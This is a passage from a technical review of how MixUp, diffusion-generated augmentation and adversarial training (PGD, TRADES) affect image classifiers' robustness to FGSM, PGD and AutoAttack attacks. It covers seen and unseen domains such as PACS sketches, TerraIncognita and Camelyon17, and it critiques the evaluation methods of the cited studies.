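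The lead is a warning sign because FGSM tries only one altered version of each image. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst images that a multi-step search can find, so its accuracy should fall only moderately under a stronger attack. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. MixUp lowers the loss along lines between training images. This can change the loss near an image so that the network still classifies the FGSM version correctly, as in the one-pixel example, but misclassifies other versions that are just as similar to the original. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

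The comparison is also loose because Verma and colleagues don't state the FGSM budget for their own networks, and the adversarially trained network had a different architecture.

To check for gradient masking, they ran 200 steps of PGD with no limit on the total change. Accuracy fell to 1% for MixUp and 0% for Manifold MixUp, which they take as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their gains. The check shows that the gradients eventually lead to wrong answers, but the FGSM scores depend on whether a single gradient step can find them with only a small change to the image, which the check doesn't test.

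### Puzzle Mix and other ways of combining images

Later methods combine images without averaging every pixel. CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area. The rectangle may contain only background, or it may cover the labelled object in the image beneath it. *Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) is designed to avoid both problems.

Puzzle Mix computes the gradient of the loss for each pixel and treats pixels with large gradients as important. It divides the two images being mixed into a grid of between 2 × 2 and 16 × 16 cells and decides for each cell whether to show the first image, the second or an equal blend. It then moves the cells of each image so that the important parts are visible. Penalties discourage patchy results and long moves. Computing the gradients requires an extra pass through the network for each batch.

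Kim and colleagues compared these methods under FGSM. They used a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 photographs.

| Training | CIFAR-100, wide network, clean | CIFAR-100, wide network, FGSM | CIFAR-100, 18 layers, FGSM | Tiny-ImageNet, 18 layers, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.86% | 36.08% | 11.11% | 8.15% |
| MixUp | 81.73% | 43.40% | 29.91% | 11.32% |
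| Manifold MixUp | 82.60% | 39.30% | 26.91% | 10.75% |
| CutMix | 82.50% | 20.66% | 13.62% | 12.81% |
| Puzzle Mix | 84.05% | 36.29% | 20.53% | 7.48% |

MixUp gains 3 to 19 points, depending on the network and dataset. CutMix loses 15 points on the wide network but is the best of the five on Tiny-ImageNet. Manifold MixUp trails MixUp in all three FGSM tests, although it led in every comparison by Verma and colleagues. The rankings vary so much that an FGSM result on one network is a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

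Clean accuracy is no guide either. Puzzle Mix has the highest clean accuracy in the table, yet MixUp beats it under FGSM every time.

Kim and colleagues got a much better FGSM score with a version of Puzzle Mix that adds a one-step adversarial change to about a tenth of the images before combining them. On the wide network, this version scored 52.8% under FGSM but 9.8% under seven steps of PGD. Reporting only the FGSM score would therefore overstate the network's robustness by at least 43 percentage points.

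The A1 training recipe also uses MixUp and CutMix, and its apparent robustness nearly vanished under AutoAttack in tests by Hesse and colleagues. A1 makes many other changes, so this result cannot be attributed to MixUp alone.

### Mixing at test time

Images can also be blended at test time, before a MixUp-trained network classifies them. Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) argue in *Mixup Inference* that without this step, much of what the network learnt about blends goes unused. They mix each test image with many different clean images, one at a time, and average the predictions.

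If the test image is x₀ + δ, where δ is the attacker's change, and the partner is x_s, the network receives

$$\lambda x_0+\lambda\delta+(1-\lambda)x_s$$

Mixing multiplies the attacker's change by λ, so with λ = 0.5, a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. The attacker also can't know which partner images the defender will draw.

However, mixing weakens the original image by the same factor, so the change is as large relative to the image as before. The defence relies on the averaging to recover the original content. On clean images, partners from the predicted class should ideally leave predictions unchanged, while partners from other classes lower the network's confidence in the right answer.

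The random partners also complicate evaluation because they can mask the gradients, so a fair attack has to average gradients over many draws. Pang and colleagues test attacks adapted to their defence, but only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The method would have another problem on an unseen domain, because it would blend each test image with source images. The network would have to classify, for example, a sketch blended with a photograph. MixUp trained it on blends of source images, so there is no particular reason to expect orderly predictions on such a blend.

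Pang and colleagues judge that MixUp usually improves robustness less than adversarial training does, but takes much less computation and keeps accuracy on clean images high. Their judgment is more cautious than the FGSM results on CIFAR-10 would suggest, and probably closer to the truth.

### MixUp without classic augmentation

The original MixUp experiments also used classic augmentation. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, tested how much each part contributes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with MixUp, Manifold MixUp, CutMix and CutOut, which blanks a square of the image. On CIFAR-10 they also tried replacing training images with generated ones. They used each method alone and with classic augmentation.

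They also tested ten probabilities of altering a training image, from 10% to 100%, and trained three networks for each setting. Their attack was PGD with 100 steps, each a fifth of the budget. Those steps can cross the allowed range ten times, so the attack is much more thorough than those in the earlier tests.

Used alone, MixUp, Manifold MixUp and CutMix all made the networks clearly less robust than training without augmentation. With MixUp and CutMix, robustness fell substantially as the share of altered images rose. CutOut reduced robustness slightly, while generated images had little effect or improved it slightly.

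Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that every method combined with classic augmentation did better than no augmentation, but the improvement seems to come from classic augmentation. They rate classic augmentation as a significant improvement to robustness when used alone, but only a slight one when combined with MixUp. Adding MixUp to classic augmentation therefore appears to have reduced robustness somewhat, although the large gain in clean accuracy remained.

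These differences appear only at very small budgets. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues base their main comparison on an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, because larger budgets leave too little accuracy to compare. Even at 1/255, the CIFAR-10 networks mislabelled roughly 60% to 95% of the images. At 8/255, none kept more than about 0.25% accuracy, whatever augmentation they were trained with. MixUp's 71.51% under FGSM came from a similar network on the same dataset, so the weakness of the attack probably explains nearly all of that apparent robustness.

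The harm from MixUp seems to contradict both the theorem of Zhang, Deng and colleagues and the finding by Zhang, Cisse and colleagues that MixUp networks have smaller gradients. But Zhang, Cisse and colleagues measured those gradients at points between training images, where MixUp directly shapes the network. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues moved test images in random directions and counted how often the predicted label changed. Networks trained with MixUp or CutMix alone were among those whose labels changed most often, and such networks were generally the easiest to attack. The two findings are compatible if MixUp smooths the network along the lines between images and makes it rougher in other directions.

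Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest another explanation, that MixUp teaches the network to use features that attackers can exploit. These features predict the label well but mean nothing to people. The researchers compared augmented images with two sets of images from earlier research, one containing mainly features that an attack-resistant network uses and the other containing exploitable features. The most similar image was in the exploitable set for 52.8% of MixUp images, compared with 13.4% of classically augmented images.

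This evidence is weaker than the attack results. Most classically augmented images were closest to another image of their own kind, so few matched either set. Among images that matched either set, the exploitable set accounted for 73% with MixUp and 60% with classic augmentation, a much smaller gap. The measure also depends on which network is used to compute similarity.

The baseline is the most important choice in a test on an unseen domain. ERM in DomainBed already includes classic augmentation, so a fair test compares classic augmentation alone with classic augmentation plus MixUp. Also testing a network trained with neither and one trained with only MixUp would show which augmentation changed the robust accuracy. The developer should use source validation images to choose α and the share of mixed images, since both can change the result.

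## MixUp and diffusion-generated images tested on unseen sketches

Hemati and colleagues used the attacked-sketch test on PACS to compare MixUp with their own method, Cross Domain Generative Augmentation (CDGA). They compared five networks with the same architecture but different training images. One was trained without augmentation, one with classic augmentation and one with MixUp. The other two were trained with CDGA or its variant CDGA*, which both add images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

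### How CDGA makes its images

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. To redraw an existing picture, the software usually adds noise to it first, so the result keeps some of the original layout but follows the prompt. CDGA uses an existing diffusion model without training it further.

1. Take a labelled source image, such as a painting of a dog.
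2. Write one prompt for each source domain, made up of the class and a short description of the style. For cartoons, the prompt is "a dog, cartoon, cartoonish".
3. Generate b new images from the painting with each prompt, and label them all "dog".
4. Train with ERM on the original and generated images together.

The prompts include the image's own domain, so the model also repaints the painting as another painting. With d source domains, N training images become

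$$N'=N\,(1+b\,d)$$

With sketches as the target and b = 1, CDGA expands the 6,062 source images to 24,248. CDGA* adds a prompt that describes the target domain, which brings the total to 6,062 × 5 = 30,310. With b = 4, the highest value Hemati and colleagues tried, CDGA would produce a total of 78,806 images.

The generated images are meant to fill the gaps between domains. MixUp can also combine a painting of a dog with a cartoon of one, but it overlays the two images, whereas the diffusion model generates a single dog in a style between the two. In Verma and colleagues' rotation task, generated in-between images worked far better than averaged pixels, which gives some reason to expect CDGA to do better than MixUp. However, the diffusion model may generate an image that no longer looks like a dog, which makes its label wrong.

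### The result under attack

Hemati and colleagues attacked the sketches using FGSM with increasing perturbation size ρ and PGD with an increasing number of steps K. They plot the accuracies and conclude that the CDGA and CDGA* networks were more robust than those trained with classic augmentation or MixUp. They don't discuss how MixUp compared with classic augmentation, so their finding supports using generated images but doesn't settle whether MixUp helps.

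Hemati and colleagues don't give the budget or step size for PGD in their description of the attack. They also don't name the architecture or say how many networks they trained for each method or how they selected them. The appendices contain prompts, accuracy tables and dataset code, but none of these details.

The dataset code shows that the images are normalised on loading. If the attack was applied to these normalised images, a ρ of 0.1 would change each pixel value by about 6 brightness steps. If it was applied to pixels on a 0 to 1 scale, the change would be 25.5 steps. The order of the methods is meaningful either way, because the same attack was used on all of them, but readers can't compare the accuracies with results from other papers.

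If each curve comes from a single network, a small lead could also be due to chance. The comparison doesn't include an adversarially trained network, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the possible robustness CDGA achieves. Hemati and colleagues also didn't run AutoAttack, so CDGA's robustness could prove as fragile as that of the A1 training recipe.

### Accuracy on sketches without an attack

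Hemati and colleagues also measured clean accuracy with DomainBed, whose ERM baseline includes classic augmentation. The first column of numbers below shows accuracy averaged over all four PACS domains as targets, with target images used to select the model. The other columns show accuracy on sketches alone under each of the three selection rules.

| Training | Four targets, selected on target images | Sketches, selected on source images | Sketches, selected on a held-out source domain | Sketches, selected on target images |
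|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7% | 79.3% | 74.8% | 82.7% |
| MixUp | 86.8% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 80.8% |
| CDGA | 89.6% | 84.8% | 82.5% | 86.2% |
| CDGA* | 90.4% | 84.3% | 81.9% | 85.7% |

Averaged over the four targets, MixUp and ERM are practically equal. In the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed results, ERM was slightly ahead under the same rule (87.1% to 86.4%), so the order isn't stable.

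Despite its average result, MixUp trails ERM under all three rules when the target is sketches, the one domain that matters for the attack test. The 3.5-point gap under source validation isn't conclusive, because its standard error is about 2 points. But MixUp also trails on DomainNet's sketch domain under all three rules, by 1.6 to 2.6 points and with much smaller standard errors. On PACS paintings, MixUp is ahead of ERM under every rule. One possible reason is that a blend of a photograph and a cartoon looks a little like a painting but nothing like a sketch's black lines on white paper.

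MixUp slightly raises clean accuracy in unseen domains on some datasets and slightly lowers it on others. When models are selected on source images, it gains 1.6 points on OfficeHome, loses 1.7 on DomainNet, and hardly changes VLCS. The first DomainBed results also show a gain of 1.7 points on the wildlife photographs of TerraIncognita. MixUp has a much stronger record on familiar images. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still uses the PACS scores for ERM and MixUp from these runs as its baselines.

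MixUp may help more when some training labels are wrong. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) tested PACS with 10% label noise, and MixUp averaged 83.6% against 82.0% for ERM. The largest gain was again on paintings, at 3.1 points. On sketches, MixUp led by only 0.7 points, less than the standard error of ERM's score.

CDGA's lead on clean sketches is much more solid. It beats ERM by 5.5 points under source validation and by 7.7 under the held-out-domain rule, and both gaps exceed four standard errors. Under source validation, its gain is also larger on sketches than on any other PACS domain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a method that learns to transform images from one domain into another. It beat the other methods tested by nearly two points on average and by nearly seven on sketches. So translating images between styles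 seems to help most when the target looks least like the sources.

### Whether MixUp combined images from different domains

The table uses Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's inter-domain variant of MixUp, which blends images from random pairs of domains. For the attack test, Hemati and colleagues write only "MixUp", and they describe simple augmentation in general as closing gaps within each domain. So it's unclear whether the attacked network was trained on blends of photographs and cartoons, or mostly on blends of images from the same domain.

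If both methods combined domains, CDGA's lead is evidence that generating new images works better than averaging pixels. If the MixUp network was trained on images blended without regard to domain, or only within domains, the lead could come simply from CDGA's combining of domains.

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, found that deliberately choosing pairs also changes how often each kind of image appears in training, and that this change alone explains some of the improvement. PACS has 2,344 cartoons and 1,670 photographs. If a developer pairs every cartoon with a photograph, each photograph appears about 1.4 times as often as each cartoon, even if the images are never blended. A fair test of inter-domain MixUp would include a network that trains on the same pairs without mixing them.

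### Higher starting accuracy and more images

CDGA may lead under attack simply because it leads on clean sketches. If an attack halved every network's accuracy, starting from the source-validation scores, CDGA would fall from 84.8% to 42.4% and MixUp from 75.8% to 37.9%. CDGA would still be 4.5 points ahead, although both networks kept the same share of their accuracy. CDGA's robust accuracy would have to be more than 1.12 times MixUp's, or 1.07 times that of classic augmentation, to show that it makes a network harder to attack. Hemati and colleagues don't make this comparison.

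If a network leads under attack only because it recognised more sketches to begin with, its lead will disappear as the attack gets stronger and every network's accuracy approaches zero.

The number of images is another possible cause, because CDGA trains on four times as many as the other methods. Hemati and colleagues ran something close to the missing control, but only without an attack. They tested SDGA, a single-domain variant that generates images without crossing between domains. These are SDGA's average accuracies on PACS.

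| Training | Selected on source images | Selected on target images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 86.7% |
| SDGA, guided by class and domain text | 85.9% | 87.5% |
| SDGA, guided by images | 87.5% | 89.5% |
| CDGA, guided by text | 88.5% | 89.6% |

Among the text-guided versions, crossing domains adds 2.6 points under source validation and 2.1 under selection on target images, which supports the idea behind CDGA. But the image-guided version, which never crosses domains, comes within 0.1 points of CDGA when the model is selected on target images. Good generated images of any kind therefore seem to provide much of the benefit. Attacking the SDGA networks too would have shown whether this also holds for robustness.

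The diffusion-generated images contain some of what the generator learnt from web images, which gives the networks trained on them an advantage that the MixUp and classic networks lack. The comparison is realistic, since anyone can download such a generator, but it can't separate the effect of the augmentation from the effect of the generator's earlier training.

### Smaller gaps between domains

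Hemati and colleagues give two explanations for CDGA's success. The first, which they support with several measurements, is that CDGA narrows the gaps between domains.

One measurement counts near-duplicates. CLIP turns each picture into a list of features, and a generated image counts as a near-duplicate if the cosine similarity between its features and those of a real image is above 0.95. Both versions of CDGA produced near-duplicates of real sketches, and CDGA* produced more. Both versions also reduced diversity shift, which estimates how much of the target consists of features that are new to the training data.

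The third compares the curvature of the loss in two domains. It uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, computed for the network's last layer on a source domain and on the sketches. If the matrices are similar, a small change in the weights that suits one domain should also suit the other. The two matrices differed less for CDGA and CDGA* than for ERM throughout the comparison.

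Narrower gaps would explain the higher clean accuracy on sketches. They wouldn't necessarily make an attack remove a smaller share of that accuracy, since a network can recognise sketches well and still have steep gradients around them. A developer could check by plotting the share of clean accuracy that CDGA and ERM each keep at several attack budgets. If narrower gaps are the whole cause, the two shares should be about the same.

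The explanation also implies that CDGA* should beat CDGA on sketches, because its images are closer to the target. Even without an attack, though, CDGA* scored about half a point lower under every selection rule. The differences are within the noise, but there is no sign of the expected gain. Describing the target did add roughly four to six points on cartoons. Perhaps Stable Diffusion's cartoons resemble PACS cartoons more closely than its sketches resemble PACS sketches.

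### Flatter minima

The second explanation concerns the weights of the trained network. Training ends near a minimum, a setting of the weights where the loss is low. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises quickly. Hemati and colleagues measured sharpness as

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le r}\;L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)$$

where θ is the list of weights, L is the average loss and r limits the size of the change Δ. CDGA and CDGA* reached flatter minima than ERM on PACS. Hemati and colleagues take this to explain why the networks generalise better. They didn't include MixUp in this measurement, so it can't explain why CDGA beat MixUp under attack.

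An attacker changes pixels and leaves the weights alone, so the link to robustness needs an argument. Suppose the first layer multiplies an image x by a matrix of weights W. If the attacker adds δ to the image, the output moves by Wδ. A change in the weights can have the same effect:

$$\Big(W+\frac{W\delta\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|_2^2}\Big)x=Wx+W\delta=W(x+\delta)$$

This weight change has size ‖Wδ‖₂/‖x‖₂, which is small when the attack changes the output only slightly relative to the image's norm. A network that is robust to every small weight change should therefore be robust to small changes to an image.

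The argument has a gap, because sharpness is about one weight change applied to all images at once, whereas an attacker chooses a different perturbation for every image. In symbols, with ℓₖ as the loss on image k,

$$\max_{\Delta}\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \ell_k(\theta+\Delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_k\max_{\Delta_k}\ell_k(\theta+\Delta_k)$$

Flatness keeps the left side low, but resistance to attack requires the right side to be low, and it can be much larger. A weight change that makes the model misclassify one image out of 6,062 barely raises the average loss, but the attacker needs only to find such a change for each image separately.

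Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, develop the idea for whole networks. They prove that augmentation leads to flatter minima if it can produce every image within some small distance of each original, and derive a limit on the error in a new domain. Their theory doesn't cover MixUp, because MixUp changes the labels. CDGA doesn't obviously fit either, because it adds only a few redrawn versions of each image, which may all be far from the original.

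The error limit is also uninformative for sketches. One of its terms is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to any set of images. Photographs and sketches are so easy to tell apart that this term is almost 1, which is the highest possible error rate.

Yoo and Yoon also tested five augmentation methods. AugMix blends several edited copies of an image with the original, PixMix blends in other pictures, RandAugment applies random edits, and DeepAug and StyleAug use image-to-image networks to change the style. The table shows accuracies under PGD with an ℓ2 budget, calculated from the reported error rates.

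| Training | Sharpness on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 under attack | Tiny-ImageNet under attack | PACS, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.28 | 22.3% | 42.1% | 79.8% |
| AugMix | 7.42 | 29.3% | 38.9% | 82.1% |
| RandAugment | 7.32 | 23.7% | 41.1% | 83.4% |
| PixMix | 9.19 | 34.8% | 36.4% | 79.5% |
| DeepAug | 11.13 | 8.9% | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| StyleAug | 19.84 | 8.9% | 16.5% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the results fit the theory. The three methods with flatter minima than ERM made the network harder to attack, and the two with sharper minima made it easier. The Tiny-ImageNet results don't fit, because every method except StyleAug reached a flatter minimum than ERM, yet three of those four networks were easier to attack than the ERM network. Yoo and Yoon conclude that the relationship holds strongly, but that seems to overstate the results.

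The sharpness measures don't always agree with one another either. By a different measure, DeepAug had by far the flattest minimum of the six on CIFAR-10, although it was among the easiest to attack.

StyleAug is the most relevant of the five, because it changes the style of images much as CDGA does. It had the highest clean accuracy on PACS and the lowest accuracy under attack on both other datasets. Yoo and Yoon didn't attack PACS images, so these results don't contradict Hemati and colleagues. But they are good evidence that a method can improve accuracy in unseen domains while making a network more vulnerable to attack.

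With an ℓ∞ budget, the kind FGSM normally uses, no network kept more than about 1.5% accuracy on any dataset, and on CIFAR-10 all five augmentations did slightly worse than ERM. The budget was probably too large to reveal differences between networks that never trained on attacked images.

If flatness makes CDGA robust, its networks should keep a larger share of their accuracy under attack than ERM networks do, on photographs as well as on sketches. A network trained to reach a flat minimum on the original PACS images alone should also gain a similar amount of robustness. *DGSAM* (2025) describes one way to train such a network. It reduces the sharpness of the loss in each source domain separately, because the average loss can be flat even when the loss in one domain is sharp. Measuring how well a network trained this way classifies attacked sketches would be an easy test of the explanation.

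### Later work on generated images

Nobody seems to have repeated the attacked-sketch experiment independently. Hemati and colleagues published two more versions of their study. *Leveraging Generative Foundation Models for Domain Generalization*, a workshop paper, attributes CDGA's success to smaller gaps between domains and mentions neither flat minima nor attacks in its abstract. The journal article, *Beyond Loss Functions* (Hemati, Beitollahi and colleagues, 2024), repeats the claims that CDGA reduces sharpness and improves robustness to adversarial changes.

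Other researchers have mainly pursued clean accuracy. Huang, Chen and colleagues object that CDGA needs massive computation and still falls short of the best results, though they were promoting their own diffusion-based method. *PAPT++* (2026) also trains on generated images, but starts from a single source domain. It extends the method introduced in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), where "adversarial" refers to how the method tunes the generator's prompts. With a ResNet-50 on PACS, PAPT++ averaged 79.37% clean accuracy on the three unseen domains, 2.53 points more than the earlier method.

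*DiffuseMix* (2024) tests classifiers trained with diffusion-generated images under attack, but on images from the training domain. It reports lower error under FGSM than earlier mixing methods on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. However, its FGSM error rates for MixUp, 23.16% and 43.41%, are hard to reconcile with the rates of about 70% and 89% that Kim and colleagues found for 18-layer networks on these datasets. Either the attack in *DiffuseMix* was very weak or the table gives error rates for something other than attacked images.

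The closest later test on PACS is in *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which specifies its attack as 20 PGD steps at ε = 2/255. Its networks train on unlabelled images from the target domain, so the results can't confirm or refute the ranking of CDGA and MixUp on an unseen domain.

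## Adversarial training on the source domains

MixUp and generated images change the training data without accounting for an attacker. In adversarial training, the developer creates new attacks on the training images at every step and trains the network to label the attacked images correctly. If the target domain is unseen, the developer can attack only source images, so the method helps on target domains such as sketches or another hospital's slides only if the robustness carries over to them.

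### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here S is the distribution of source images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For each batch, the developer runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The update changes the gradients, so the next batch needs new attacks. Each PGD step adds a forward and backward pass, so ten steps make training take about eleven times as long.

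If the loss were low for every allowed change to an image, no attack within the budget could succeed on that image. But PGD only approximates the worst change, and the training objective, like the MixUp theorem, covers only source images.

Training on adversarial perturbations defends against attacks far better than training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with ε = 0.25 to attack a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network's error rate under attack was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random noise of the same size, and 17.9% after training on both clean and FGSM images.

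Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, and a linear model with two classes shows why. Suppose a pixel value is on average μ above the midpoint in one class and μ below it in the other. With weight w, the pixel adds wμ to the average margin on clean images, but only w(μ − ε) under an attack that can shift each pixel by up to ε. If μ is smaller than ε, the pixel reduces the average margin under attack, so adversarial training pushes its weight towards zero. Thousands of such pixels can be very informative together, and the model loses that information on clean images too.

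Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) construct an extreme case in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a line into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every clean point correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%, because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives every point the same label is 50% accurate with or without an attack.

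### The mixed loss and TRADES

A developer can keep some of the faint clues by training on clean images as well:

$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_{\mathrm{adv}}),y\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues used this loss with λ = 0.5. A larger λ puts more weight on clean accuracy and less on robustness. But the mixed loss doesn't always give higher clean accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 comparison by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, a mixed loss gave 85.25% clean accuracy and 45.89% accuracy under PGD, while the pure min-max objective gave 87.30% and 47.04%.

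Their own method, TRADES, has one term for each part of robust risk, the errors without an attack and those the attack adds:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

D measures how far the predicted probabilities move under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. D has its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to the image before the first PGD step.

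The weight β sets the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. Researchers are still trying to ease this trade-off. *Generalist++* (2025), for example, combines several base learners into one network.

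The second TRADES term doesn't use the true label, so it rewards predictions that stay the same under attack whether or not they are right. A classifier that always gives the same answer makes this term zero. The first term prevents this on source images, but nothing prevents it on an unseen domain, where a stable prediction may well be wrong.

### Results on four datasets

The main evidence on unseen domains comes from Alhamoud and colleagues. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and TerraIncognita, holding out each domain in turn and averaging the results across held-out domains. They compared ordinary training (ERM), what they call PGD training (the mixed loss with λ = 0.5 and five PGD steps), and TRADES with β = 3.

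The perturbation budget was 2/255 in both training and testing. The tests used AutoAttack and 20-step PGD. The table gives averages over four random seeds.

| Dataset | Training | Source, clean | Source, AutoAttack | Target, clean | Target, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Ordinary | 94.69% | 1.56% | 80.24% | 0.34% |
| PACS | PGD | 92.83% | 76.00% | 75.29% | 56.69% |
| PACS | TRADES | 91.16% | 79.89% | 72.32% | 57.96% |
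| OfficeHome | Ordinary | 77.08% | 0.03% | 58.88% | 0.00% |
| OfficeHome | PGD | 72.04% | 52.32% | 52.19% | 34.03% |
| OfficeHome | TRADES | 69.12% | 54.52% | 48.47% | 35.79% |
| VLCS | Ordinary | 84.34% | 0.00% | 74.55% | 0.00% |
| VLCS | PGD | 79.70% | 58.76% | 69.15% | 47.12% |
| VLCS | TRADES | 78.58% | 63.01% | 69.36% | 52.78% |
| TerraIncognita | Ordinary | 86.72% | 0.00% | 44.10% | 0.00% |
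| TerraIncognita | PGD | 71.62% | 52.85% | 27.53% | 3.96% |
| TerraIncognita | TRADES | 69.81% | 58.64% | 25.27% | 5.49% |

On PACS, PGD training raised robust accuracy in the unseen domain from almost zero to more than 50%. Both figures are averages over photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, so they don't show the accuracy on attacked sketches alone.

The result doesn't seem to be an artefact of a weak attack. The PGD-trained PACS models had a target accuracy of 55.82% under PGD and 56.69% under AutoAttack. Oddly, accuracy was slightly higher under the stronger attack, but the gap is well within the variation between seeds.

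PGD training lowered clean accuracy more on the target domain than on the source domains for all four datasets. On PACS, clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points on source images and by 5.0 points on target images. A developer who measured this drop only on source validation images would have underestimated the drop on target images by more than half.

TRADES isn't clearly better than PGD training on PACS. It gained 1.3 points of robust accuracy on the target, about 1.4 standard errors, and lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy, about six standard errors. On VLCS it gained 5.7 points of robust accuracy without losing clean accuracy.

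Anyone repeating the study should check the number of attack steps used in training. The paper reports five, but the published code defaults to ten steps of ε/4. Five steps of that size are too few to get from one end of the allowed perturbation range to the other.

### Why TerraIncognita is different

The next table shows the share of clean accuracy that the networks kept under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | PGD training, source | PGD training, target | TRADES, source | TRADES, target |
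|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 82% | 75% | 88% | 80% |
| OfficeHome | 73% | 65% | 79% | 74% |
| VLCS | 74% | 68% | 80% | 76% |
| TerraIncognita | 74% | 14% | 84% | 22% |

On the first three datasets, the share fell by only four to eight points between source and target, so most of the loss of robust accuracy came from lower clean accuracy. On TerraIncognita, the share fell drastically.

Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share kept, so the fall from source to target splits into two factors:

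$$\frac{\text{robust}_T}{\text{robust}_S}=\frac{\text{clean}_T}{\text{clean}_S}\times\frac{\text{share}_T}{\text{share}_S}$$

With PGD training on PACS, robust accuracy on the target domain is 0.75 times that on the source domains. Clean accuracy is 0.81 times as high, and the share of it that remains under attack is 0.92 times as high. On TerraIncognita, robust accuracy is only 0.07 times as high, and the two factors are 0.38 and 0.19. If the TerraIncognita models had kept the same share of their clean accuracy under attack on the target as on the sources, their robust accuracy there would have been 20.3%. It was 3.96%, so lower clean accuracy can't account for the whole loss.

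One likely reason is that the networks classified many images correctly by only a small margin. TerraIncognita has ten classes, and a network that recognises 27.5% of the animals at a new camera site probably got some of them right by luck or from a weak clue, so a small change can overturn those answers. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy far more here than on the other datasets, by 15.1 points on the sources and 16.6 on the target. Animals in wildlife photographs can be small, dark or partly hidden, and adversarial training may teach a network to ignore the faint details that reveal them.

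The shares in the table are ratios of averages over four camera sites, so a network that failed completely at some sites and did better at others could produce the same shares.

### Whether source robustness predicts target robustness

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that models with higher robustness on the source domains consistently have higher robustness on the target domain. Li and colleagues found the same trend across hundreds of models. This trend is useful because a developer can measure robustness on the source domains without any target images.

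The results on the four datasets support using robust accuracy on the sources to rank training methods within one dataset. At 2/255, TRADES was more robust than PGD training on every set of sources and on every target. But robust accuracy on the sources doesn't predict how much robustness will remain on the target. PGD-trained models had almost the same robust accuracy on the OfficeHome and TerraIncognita sources, 52.3% and 52.9%, but 34.0% and 4.0% on the targets.

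Alhamoud and colleagues also trained and tested separate models at 4/255. On PACS targets, PGD training gave 70.97% clean accuracy and 45.48% under AutoAttack. The ranking of PGD training and TRADES held on three datasets but not on OfficeHome, where PGD training led by 2.7 points on the sources and TRADES led by 1.2 points on the target. This exception may be due to chance, because TRADES results on the OfficeHome sources varied so much between seeds.

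At the larger budget on PACS, TRADES's clean source accuracy fell from 91.16% to 66.71%, and its robust target accuracy was ten points below that of PGD training. On VLCS, doubling the budget lowered TRADES's clean source accuracy by only 2.9 points. The PACS result therefore looks more like a training failure than an unavoidable tradeoff for robustness, and a developer should probably retune β whenever ε changes.

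### Slides from an unseen hospital

Alhamoud and colleagues ran the same comparison on Camelyon17, training on slides from four hospitals and testing on the fifth.

| Training | Source, clean | Source, AutoAttack | Unseen hospital, clean | Unseen hospital, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.48% | 0.44% | 93.56% | 0.10% |
| PGD | 95.31% | 83.33% | 91.41% | 61.04% |
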